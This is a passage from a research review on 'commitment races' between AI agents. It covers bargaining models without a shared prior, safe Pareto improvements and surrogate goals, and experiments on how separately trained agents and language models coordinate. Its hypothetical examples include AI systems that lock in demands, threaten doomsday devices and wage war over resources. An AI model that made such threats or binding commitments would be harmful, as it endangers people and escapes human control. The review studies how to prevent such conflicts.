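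A modest demand works better against such a belief. If Ann asks for little, accepting is attractive, so Ben will wait only if he thinks she is about to give in. When she doesn't, he quickly concludes that she is bound, and accepts. So her best plan is to demand only the share she can guarantee, plus enough to compensate her for any delay. If the chance that she is bound is 1 in 10 and the discount rate is 5 per cent a week, she starts by asking for 30 per cent and raises her demand steadily until she asks for everything after 24 weeks.

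The compensation matters a lot. If Ann has to keep the same demand throughout, she can guarantee only about 12 per cent.

The same plan is best when both players may become bound, though Ben might now be bound to a demand for everything. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming bound, Ann's guarantee falls by a tenth, to about 27 per cent. In the existing models, by contrast, the division depends heavily on which player is more likely to be bound.

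Wolitzky's approach resembles worst-case choice, which led Alice to yield in Chicken. When there is a pie to divide, however, an agent that reasons this way can still claim a share, and two such agents may make compatible demands. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of being bound, each starts by asking for 30 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent unclaimed. But their opening demands rise with the chance of being bound, and once that chance exceeds about 37 per cent for each agent, the demands add up to more than the whole pie. If AI systems can bind themselves much more reliably than people can, this kind of caution might not keep their demands compatible.

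Knowing Ann's guaranteed minimum also does little to predict the outcome. Wolitzky proves that Ann could reasonably expect any share from that minimum up to nearly the whole pie, depending on what she believes about Ben. The minimum doesn't rise even if we also assume that each player knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

### Which results need a common prior

Many economic models use the common-prior assumption, under which players start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have different information. Equilibrium models usually also assume that each player correctly predicts the other's strategy. An agent with no prior or an arbitrary one may violate the first assumption, and a hidden prior makes the second hard to satisfy.

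| Model | What the players have to agree on | What happens if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawford's model in Dutta's version | How likely each is to be stuck, and what each will do | The *q*² result no longer follows, and conflict may be more or less frequent |
| Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, simplified as above | Only that neither player's commitment is certain to hold | Both still try to commit |
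| Abreu and Gul | How likely each is to be obstinate, and how patient each is | The model no longer predicts who gives in |
| Wolitzky | Only that the other is rational and takes the announced plan seriously to some minimum degree | The guaranteed share remains |

The simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model is robust because Ann gains from trying to commit unless she is sure that Ben's commitment will hold. If she thinks his attempts succeed half the time and he thinks hers succeed nine times out of ten, both still try to commit. Abreu and Gul's prediction that delay will disappear is more fragile, because it requires each player to know how the other sees them. Dutta's result that small errors can prevent disagreement also assumes that the players know how their costs and errors arise.

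This pattern is discouraging for commitment races because the results that predict agreement depend heavily on shared beliefs, while one of the main routes to conflict requires very little shared belief. Without a common prior, the only optimistic result that still holds is Wolitzky's guarantee, which may be a small share of the surplus.

Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, examines a theory that many economists had treated as a separate justification for the Nash solution. The theory assumes that both bargainers see the costs of disagreement in the same way. Crawford shows that small departures from this assumption can dramatically change the theory's conclusions, depending on whether the bargainers' priors about those costs are optimistic.

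### How people avoid the predicted conflicts

People often bargain without the beliefs these models require. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. The proposer made an offer, and the responder set the smallest amount they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In one version, responders could announce a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. A responder interested only in money should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer could not do better than the 2 euros that were left. Most asked for about half instead. In another version, both players could commit at the same time. The theory suggests that proposers gain nothing by committing here, but they still committed to about half. Responders' demands moved even closer to an equal split.

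In the later rounds, players in both versions with commitment lost almost none of the money through failed agreements, while those without it still lost a significant amount. Commitment seems to have helped people coordinate on a division they already thought was fair, much as in the calculation where agents with a half-and-half norm never clash.

A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, is less encouraging. Responders did not adjust their commitments when they learned about the proposer's, so they were not the kind of responsive rivals that make early commitment advantageous. A shared idea of fairness may be the main reason people avoid a clash. An equal split of money is also an unusually obvious norm, and people might have coordinated less well if, like Karl and Nora, they had faced two plausible definitions of a fair share.

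### Applying the models to learned agents

These models take a player's probability of being bound or obstinate as given. For a learned agent, someone would have to estimate it, and the estimate for one agent may be strong evidence about another. The models of Crawford and of Abreu and Gul assume that whether one player is bound or obstinate is independent of whether the other is, but two copies of the same network could be bound or obstinate in exactly the same situations.

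Suppose that, in the simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, Ann's and Ben's commitments always succeed or fail together. If they don't realise this, both try to commit, and when *q* is 0.8, the rate of conflict rises from 64 to 80 per cent. If they do realise it, trying no longer gives either an advantage over a rival who also tries, so a small cost of trying is enough to deter them. How often similar agents end up in conflict therefore depends on whether they recognise the similarity.

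Learned agents might also not respond to evidence as the models require. Wolitzky's guarantee works because Ben eventually concludes that Ann is bound, and accepts. A learned agent in Ben's place might not treat her persistence as evidence, or might keep refusing even after concluding that she is bound. The guarantee would then fail even if Ann followed the best possible plan. A learned agent might instead concede too readily to persistent opponents, which would reward anyone who pretended to be obstinate.

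Most of these models also assume that the players know whom they are bargaining with and what they are dividing before they commit. Kokotajlo's systems commit years before they meet, when they know neither. Schelling's example of crossing letters is closer to this case, but both sides still know that the house is for sale. The models therefore explain conflict between agents that already face each other better than they explain why an agent would rush to commit while it knows very little.

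Experience could make up for some missing knowledge. The population playing Chicken can settle at 10 per cent committed even if no agent has a prior, because strategies that do badly can die out or change. But this requires many encounters, and the agents and everyone around them must be able to survive the crashes. If the first serious clash between advanced systems is also the last, their behaviour in it will depend on what they learned from smaller conflicts or from training.

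## Agreements that work without a shared prior

Agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments, but this doesn't have to end in disaster. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) change how agents bargain without leaving anyone worse off. Agents can adopt an SPI without agreeing on what is fair or on how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

### Keeping the demands and removing the war

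In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than the parliament could. A commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both commissions will raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, the countries will fight a devastating war.

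Without new instructions, the commissions would arm and then either demand the desert or refrain. To build an SPI, the parliaments publicly instruct them to leave the armies at home and to treat an unarmed clash of demands as if it were as bad as the war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions still choose between demanding and refraining, with the same rewards and penalties as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now does less harm than war would have done. The payoffs below list Aliceland first.

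| What the commissions choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so both can accept the change without knowing which row they will end up in. An ordinary compromise might be impossible. If each country is 90 per cent sure that the other will refrain, each expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from demanding the desert. No compromise can give both of them 1.5, because their payoffs never add up to more than 2. But both would accept the SPI, which raises each country's expected payoff to 1.9.

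Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments can't or won't put any probabilities on what the commissions will do. The parliaments therefore have an absent prior about the commissions' behavior, and they accept a change only if it is certain to leave them no worse off. This certainty rests on two assumptions: the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful for learned agents. A network might be less deterred by a pretend war than by a real one, and so make demands it would not otherwise have made.

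### Simulated wars and surrogate goals

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plan for work on the subject, describes two ways AI systems might do something similar. One is simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would but, if bargaining fails, simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose two systems want a resource worth 100, a war would cost each of them 30, and the first would win 60 per cent of the time. On average, a war is worth 30 to the first and 10 to the second. A simulated war with the same odds avoids the cost of fighting, so it is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second.

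Beliefs still matter a little, because both agents have to accept the lottery's odds. If each thinks it would win a war 65 per cent of the time, each expects 35 from fighting and still prefers the lottery. If each thinks it would win 75 per cent of the time, each expects 45, and the second agent would rather fight because the lottery offers it less. An even lottery would satisfy both, but they would have to agree to use it.

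The other method is a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a museum expects blackmailers to threaten its paintings. It hands its negotiations to an AI system that cares about a worthless glass marble slightly more than about the paintings. A blackmailer now does better to threaten the marble. The system gives in about as often as the museum would have, so the blackmailer loses nothing by switching. If the system refuses, the blackmailer smashes only a marble. If the system cared much less about the marble, blackmailers would go back to threatening the paintings, and if it cared much more, it would give in too often.

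### When each agent would choose to take part

An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that would benefit everyone, because it fears that agreeing would weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when agents that do have probabilistic beliefs would each choose to take part in an SPI. In its model, each agent submits a computer program that can read the other's code. The agents' beliefs about each other may be wrong, so they can still make incompatible demands.

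Each agent can add a renegotiation step to its program. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AI systems bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, each proposes a fallback. If both propose to struggle for control without doomsday devices, they do that. If the proposals don't match, they carry out their original plans. Adding the step can therefore only help an agent, as long as its rival doesn't treat it worse for having added it.

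The agents might still propose different fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each agent offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other offers. Under their assumptions, every agent is willing to include enough outcomes that each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. This minimum is roughly what an agent would get by conceding everything. If an agent offered its rival more than this minimum, the rival would have a reason to hold out for it, so the agents can't always guarantee themselves more.

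In the Chicken game of Macé and colleagues, this guarantee limits the loss from a war to 1 instead of 10. It does not help agents who only stand to lose a deal, such as Karl and Nora, who bargain with different definitions of a fair share. The worst efficient outcome for either of them is 0, which is also what they get if they fail to agree.

### Where beliefs come back in

Making clashes less harmful may also make agents more aggressive. In Chicken, Alice's threshold of 1 in 10 disappears if she loses 1 in a crash instead of 10. Binding herself is then never worse than yielding, so she might as well do it however many unresponsive drivers there are. But her loss falls to 1 only if the other driver has also adopted the SPI, and otherwise remains 10.

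Rivals will therefore want evidence that an agent hasn't raised its demands because of the SPI. DiGiovanni discusses two standards. Participation independence requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if its rival had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the rival would not take part. An agent could meet the first standard but not the second. For example, it might demand 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part, when it would have demanded 50 per cent had it known that the rival would refuse. Researchers haven't settled which standard is needed.

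Both standards depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which may be hard to establish if its prior is indeterminate. If the agent has no prior, there may be no fact about what it would have demanded, and if its prior is hidden, there is a fact but rivals may be unable to check it. A surrogate goal might avoid this problem, because rivals would only have to verify that the agent's goal had changed.

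DiGiovanni and colleagues' results also require each agent to be certain that rivals won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Such punishment looks pointless if rivals examine each other closely. But an agent that fears exploitation may avoid learning much about its rivals. It might then react only to a crude sign, such as whether they use SPIs, and bargain harder against those that do. Lukas Finnveden has also found a weakness in the published program. It offers its fallback unconditionally, so rivals have little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. Making the offer conditional may fix this, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that it does.

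Another assumption is that agents choose their programs independently. In a commitment race, an agent can announce its program early to influence the others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says the work needs a more careful check.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Aliceland can't easily tell whether Bobbesia's commission really treats a harmless clash as a war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check just by watching what the agents do. In one scheme, the agents play a "token game". Each writes a move on a piece of paper, they turn the papers over together, and then they take the real actions they agreed on in advance for that pair of moves.

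Making only the worst outcome harmless would change how the agents play, because they play the token game with their real preferences. They therefore have to adjust all the payoffs by a rule that preserves the structure of the game. In an example about two countries that dispute a sea passage, a payoff of *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. Winning stays at 5, yielding rises from 0 to 2, sharing rises from 2 to 3.2, and war rises from −10 to −4. The countries can produce the −4 on average by tossing a coin between sharing the passage and going to war, so they would sometimes have to fight a real war to keep their promise.

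Such a rule often doesn't exist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game has no SPI of this kind if two outcomes with different payoffs could arise by default and both are efficient. Chicken has two such outcomes, one for each driver who might win. A different scheme would work in Chicken, where the drivers reveal what they would have done and swerve if those plans would have led to a crash. But the drivers must reveal their original plans credibly, which is hard if their priors are hidden. All these promises also need something to enforce them, such as a court or a reputation worth protecting, and two AI systems powerful enough to start a war might have neither.

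In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let the agents pay each other, and generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine moves per player. Token games offered an SPI in 9 per cent of these games without payments and in 46 per cent with payments. But with payments, only one player could gain in 33 per cent of all games, including most of those that payments added. In another 8 per cent, both could gain but preferred different SPIs, so they would have had to bargain over which to adopt.

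Payments between the players don't help in an ordinary symmetric game of Chicken, but a bet with an outsider can. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The drivers promise never to crash in reality, and they sell a security that pays 24 if both choose "dare" in the token game. If both dare, they take a safe outcome worth 6 in total, pay the 24, and are left with −18 between them, as if they had crashed. A buyer who thinks each driver will dare one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or two thirds, for the security, and the drivers keep this money whatever happens. Only the buyer has to estimate probabilities. The scheme requires the losers to pay what they owe, and they might be unable to after a dispute over something vast.

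### Locking out the remedy

Agents may bind themselves before they think of such agreements. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs some time to verify what the other has done, and both may lock in the demand during this delay, so their demands total 120 per cent. They could have promised to back down if their demands clashed, but each may have reasoned that a rival who knew about the promise would exploit it by demanding more.

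The successors could keep their demands for 60 per cent and still use an SPI, such as settling the clash by lottery, unless their instructions also require them to fight anyone who refuses. Developers could also rule out an SPI by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans.

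DiGiovanni thinks advanced systems will probably use SPIs by default, but that this isn't overwhelmingly likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule SPIs out. A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason not to demand too much. If this is right, even careful agents have a reason to hurry here too, though they would be hurrying to adopt something that makes conflict less harmful.

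### Slowing the race down

A proposed protocol called Boomerang would give agents time to notice that their commitments conflict. Agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, and a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. During the delay, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the other agent's decision.

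Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice throws out her steering wheel, and a second later Bob throws out his, before noticing hers. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can withdraw if Alice doesn't, so he swerves. He can also use the minute to look for a better deal. If he would lose 20 by swerving and Alice would gain 10, he might offer to stop, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she stops too. She then gets 11 and he loses only 1.

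The protocol requires agents to agree on a clock but doesn't require a shared prior. However, Bob can still refuse to withdraw and hope that Alice backs down, and agents may prefer to commit somewhere that doesn't impose a delay. The protocol also works poorly for updateless agents, because they have no moment of commitment for the authority to record. Agents would still race to register because the first to do so has the advantage, though fewer races would end in a crash.

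The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry, because a rival's commitment can't influence an agent until the agent simulates the rival and sees the commitment. The agent can therefore think for as long as it likes and commit before simulating the rival.

The essay also proposes graded punishments for demands that overlap slightly. Suppose two agents have each committed to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51, so both end up with 47 per cent. Under the same rule, the two systems that each demanded 60 per cent would keep 20 per cent each, and if both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. The punishments therefore work well only if the agents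 guess each other's demands fairly accurately, which is difficult if their priors are arbitrary.

On 13 April, the author estimated a 75 per cent chance that the solution works, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent seems to gain by making an exception for any rival that committed before it could have known about the exception. Yielding to such a rival avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged the rival to commit. But if agents reason this way, those that commit knowing the least win after all, and the race returns. A commenter argued that refusing to yield still discourages whoever creates such rivals. The author thought this might be right, but was no longer sure that races end fairly. The author now defends the proposal mainly as a way to stop small overlaps from escalating.

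### How much danger remains

A safe Pareto improvement can work for any pair of demands, so it weakens the argument that arbitrary priors lead to disaster. How much it helps depends on how many agents adopt one, and on whether they then commit more often. Suppose two agents each have an independent 30 per cent chance of committing, so they clash in 9 per cent of meetings. If each also has an 80 per cent chance of having kept a fallback open, both have one in 64 per cent of clashes, which cuts disasters from 9 per cent of meetings to about 3 per cent. But if the prospect of less harmful clashes raises each agent's chance of committing to 50 per cent, they clash in 25 per cent of meetings, and disasters return to 9 per cent.

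Agents can keep a fallback open or hold their demands steady without a shared prior, but they need to think of the fallback before they commit to fighting. The hurried agents Kokotajlo describes may fail to do so.

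## Experiments on whether separately trained agents settle on compatible conventions

Agents might agree without a shared prior if training gave them the same habits. Researchers test this by comparing agents' scores in self-play and cross-play. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, often a copy of itself. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play together for the first time. The runs may use the same code and differ only in their random seeds. If both agents play well in self-play but badly in cross-play, they have learned conventions that work only within their own runs.

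### Levers and Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest example. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each gets 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, because its partner learns to choose the same one. Two such agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They could get 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play leads them away from it because it is worth less.

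Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to choose the odd lever. In each practice game, the algorithm shuffles any labels that don't affect the rules, using a different shuffle for each partner. If an agent favours one of the nine better levers, its partner in effect chooses among those nine at random, so the favoured lever pays 1/9 on average. The odd lever still pays 0.9. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to choose the odd lever, and they did as well with strangers as with their training partners.

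Hu and colleagues also used Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to score up to 25 points but can't see their own cards. They can give each other only limited hints about colour or number, so good pairs develop conventions about what a hint implies. Twelve agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

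Shuffling the colours during training raised the cross-play score to 15.32. The best version, which was also trained to predict which of its cards were playable, scored 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

The self-play agents were all excellent players, so the low cross-play scores came from arbitrary differences between them. Each agent acted on a settled expectation about what its partner would do, and the rules gave no reason to prefer one agent's expectation over another's.

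### What has improved

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without practice or earlier communication. Agents can now do this almost perfectly in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used an ordinary training algorithm with a larger entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. With a small bonus, an accident early in training can grow into a convention. If one run happens to use red hints slightly more often to mean "play", the partners adapt to each other until that meaning is fixed. A large bonus keeps both partners too unpredictable for this to happen. After training, each agent takes its most probable action.

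| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the training, every run converges to the same policy if the bonus is large enough, though that policy can be a bad one. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

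Developers who agree on a training method will still write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* with 11 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network type and learning schedule. In the game Yokai, agents scored an average of 4.89 with unfamiliar partners trained by the same version and 4.85 with unfamiliar partners trained by another. Sharing a method was therefore enough for agents to coordinate about as well across versions as within one, although the test covered only one game and one method.

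Other work reduces what developers must agree on or know beforehand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way for agents to learn which labels Other-Play should shuffle, so developers don't have to list them. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents from separate training runs choose the same card by observing what their partner is attending to.

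These methods substitute for a shared prior, but they rely on every developer wanting the same thing. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play in a fully cooperative game, the other can do no better than to use it too. When agents have to divide something, a developer may prefer a method that gets its own agent a larger share. The developers then face a bargaining problem over which training method to use, similar to the game of Chicken that Kosoy's agents faced over how quickly to give way.

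### Agents with different ideas of a good outcome

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested agents whose interests partly conflict. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Three reasonable principles favour different outcomes in this game. Maximising the total payoff favours Bach, maximising the payoff of whoever is worse off favours Stravinsky, and Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, favours tossing a coin between the two.

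Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat. Each learned to cooperate in the way that was best by a given welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes for the pair as a whole. It also learned to punish a partner that stopped cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games like the one about concerts, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function and much worse with those that had a different one.

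In a second game, the players picked up coins on a grid. They had to move onto some coins together to take them, which benefited one player more than the other. Other coins were for one player alone. The agents maximised either the total payoff or a measure that also penalised inequality. In the table, 0 means that cooperation failed completely and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two measures.

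| | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First player: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First player: equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First player: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two welfare functions scored 0.12 when assigned to the players one way and 0.92 when swapped, probably because agents clash only when each has the rule that favours it, as with Karl and Nora. In the low-scoring arrangement, the player who gains less from the shared coins would be the one who cares about equality. Agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner with a different welfare function for a cheat and punished it. Kokotajlo's two AI systems go to war for the same reason, though the punishment in this game was only a loss of coins.

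Agents that accepted either welfare function avoided most of the damage. When a partner behaved unexpectedly, they first checked whether the behaviour fitted the other function. If it did, they chose again at random which function to follow. They punished only behaviour that fitted neither. In the bad seating, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player was flexible and to 0.91 when the first player was.

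However, a flexible agent ends up following whatever welfare function a rigid partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues show that any agent that reaches efficient outcomes with partners that follow different norms can be exploited by those partners. Flexibility therefore prevents clashes but gives the other side an incentive to be rigid, and this incentive drives commitment races.

Researchers have since trained language models to bargain, usually against an opponent that doesn't change. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer faced GPT-5.4, a seller it had not met in training. The buyer closed 75 per cent of deals, up from 60.5 per cent before training, and its average reward rose from −0.27 to 0.41. Some other models closed deals more often, but frequently by conceding more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that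 training a buyer against a fixed seller moved prices in the buyer's favour. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), sellers learned against a fixed buyer, with one training run per setting.

These experiments show that learned bargaining skills can carry over to a new opponent, but not what happens when two separately trained hard bargainers meet. A buyer that learns to hold out against a seller that usually gives way could do badly against a seller that has also learned to hold out.

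Without such training, language models tend to be accommodating. They accepted most offers in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds the pair could have reached a better result. An equal split is easy to agree on, but these models had different needs and could have gained by discussing them.

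### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share conventions even if their developers never coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without penalty, but she and Bob have not agreed what the light means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5 and leaves them with a certain 5. Both players can also give up for a small reward.

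Let *s* be the probability that Alice and Bob give the light the same meaning. If Bob guesses, using the light is worth

10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 20*s* − 10,

which is more than 5 only if *s* is above 75 per cent. Two strangers have no good reason to be so confident. Yet most of the models relied on the light, and different models playing together averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned as Alice that "on" usually means cat, although it had recognised that neither meaning was better. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog.

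More capable models were not reliably better at this. Qwen3-14B found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time when it was not told this. When it was told, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The model behaved as though it and its copy shared a convention, but it had no consistent convention. Similar agents can therefore fail to coordinate even when told they are similar.

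Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving all the agents the same short set of written principles for avoiding plans that relied on arbitrary signals or arbitrary role assignments. The models then consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but they also made agents too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played. Like Other-Play, this approach requires developers to agree on something beforehand, but a paragraph of text is much easier to share than a prior.

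### How contact produces agreement

Agents in most cross-play tests keep the habits they bring to the first meeting, but Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that can learn from repeated meetings. Each population had 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its last five meetings, but the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

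With every model except Llama 2, the oldest of the four, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents whose first meeting succeeded kept the same letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those whose first meeting failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

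Critics have argued that the models might just be repeating what they had read about such experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that populations favoured particular letters even when individual agents started without a preference. With the letters Q and M, for example, populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, though single agents with no memory chose each letter about half the time. Populations also agreed when the researchers replaced the letters with random strings, which the models are unlikely to have seen.

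Contact removed differences within a population, but it can leave separate populations further apart. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents had to agree on either "her" or "his". Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual models started with nearly the same preferences. If two populations with different conventions then met, they would at first fail to coordinate, like two Hanabi agents from separate runs.

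### When a minority refuses to adapt

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few committed agents could overturn an established convention. They started with populations that had agreed on one of two letters, then introduced agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many of these agents it took to change the whole population's choice. The stronger letter is the one that populations tended to settle on when left alone.

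| Model | Population | Committed agents needed against the weaker letter | Committed agents needed against the stronger letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 | 16 |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure, while Llama 2 agents kept the stronger one until committed agents made up two thirds of the population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences within a single model in *Indirect tipping*. In populations of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change required more than 63 per cent.

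The power of a commitment therefore depended heavily on what the agents had committed to, and also on whether the other agents were responsive. Committed agents won because everyone else adapted to them. The others lost little by adapting, since every letter earned the same points, whereas a player who yields in Chicken gets a lower payoff than its opponent. If two minorities had committed to different letters, they would have lost points whenever they met, and repeated interaction could not have led them to agree.

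The speed of agreement offers only limited reassurance about advanced AI systems, because the agents agreed by failing many times, seeing what their partners had chosen and changing their own choice. The penalty for each failure was only half the reward for a success. Systems that commit themselves before they meet, or whose first failure is a war, can't learn this way.

### Habits, shared interests and binding

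The conventions in these experiments are habits, and researchers can't infer an agent's prior from its habits. A model that relies on the light might believe there is more than a 75 per cent chance that its partner shares its convention, or it might have no such belief. Many different priors would lead a Hanabi agent to discard its first card after a colour hint. Researchers therefore can't use these habits to calculate what an agent would have committed to in a different game. Habits can still clash, so two agents without priors may be as incompatible as two with arbitrary priors.

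Most of the games are also fully cooperative. In Hanabi, neither player gains by holding out, so differences between their conventions can only hurt them, whereas in Chicken differences can prevent crashes. A large gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi is therefore weak evidence about how often the same agents would crash in Chicken.

Finally, the agents had little opportunity to commit themselves. Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents come closest, because their training fixed how they would punish a partner, but they didn't choose that commitment. In the letter game, the researchers decided which agents would be committed and when they would join, whereas agents in a commitment race make those decisions themselves.

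## Tests of language models' beliefs and willingness to bind themselves

Researchers can ask a language model what probabilities it assigns and which decision theory it prefers, which they can't do with a Hanabi agent. They can then observe what the model does when it can threaten a rival or sign a contract. If its answers were consistent with each other and with its actions, that would be good evidence that the model has a prior and acts on it.

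### Eliciting a prior

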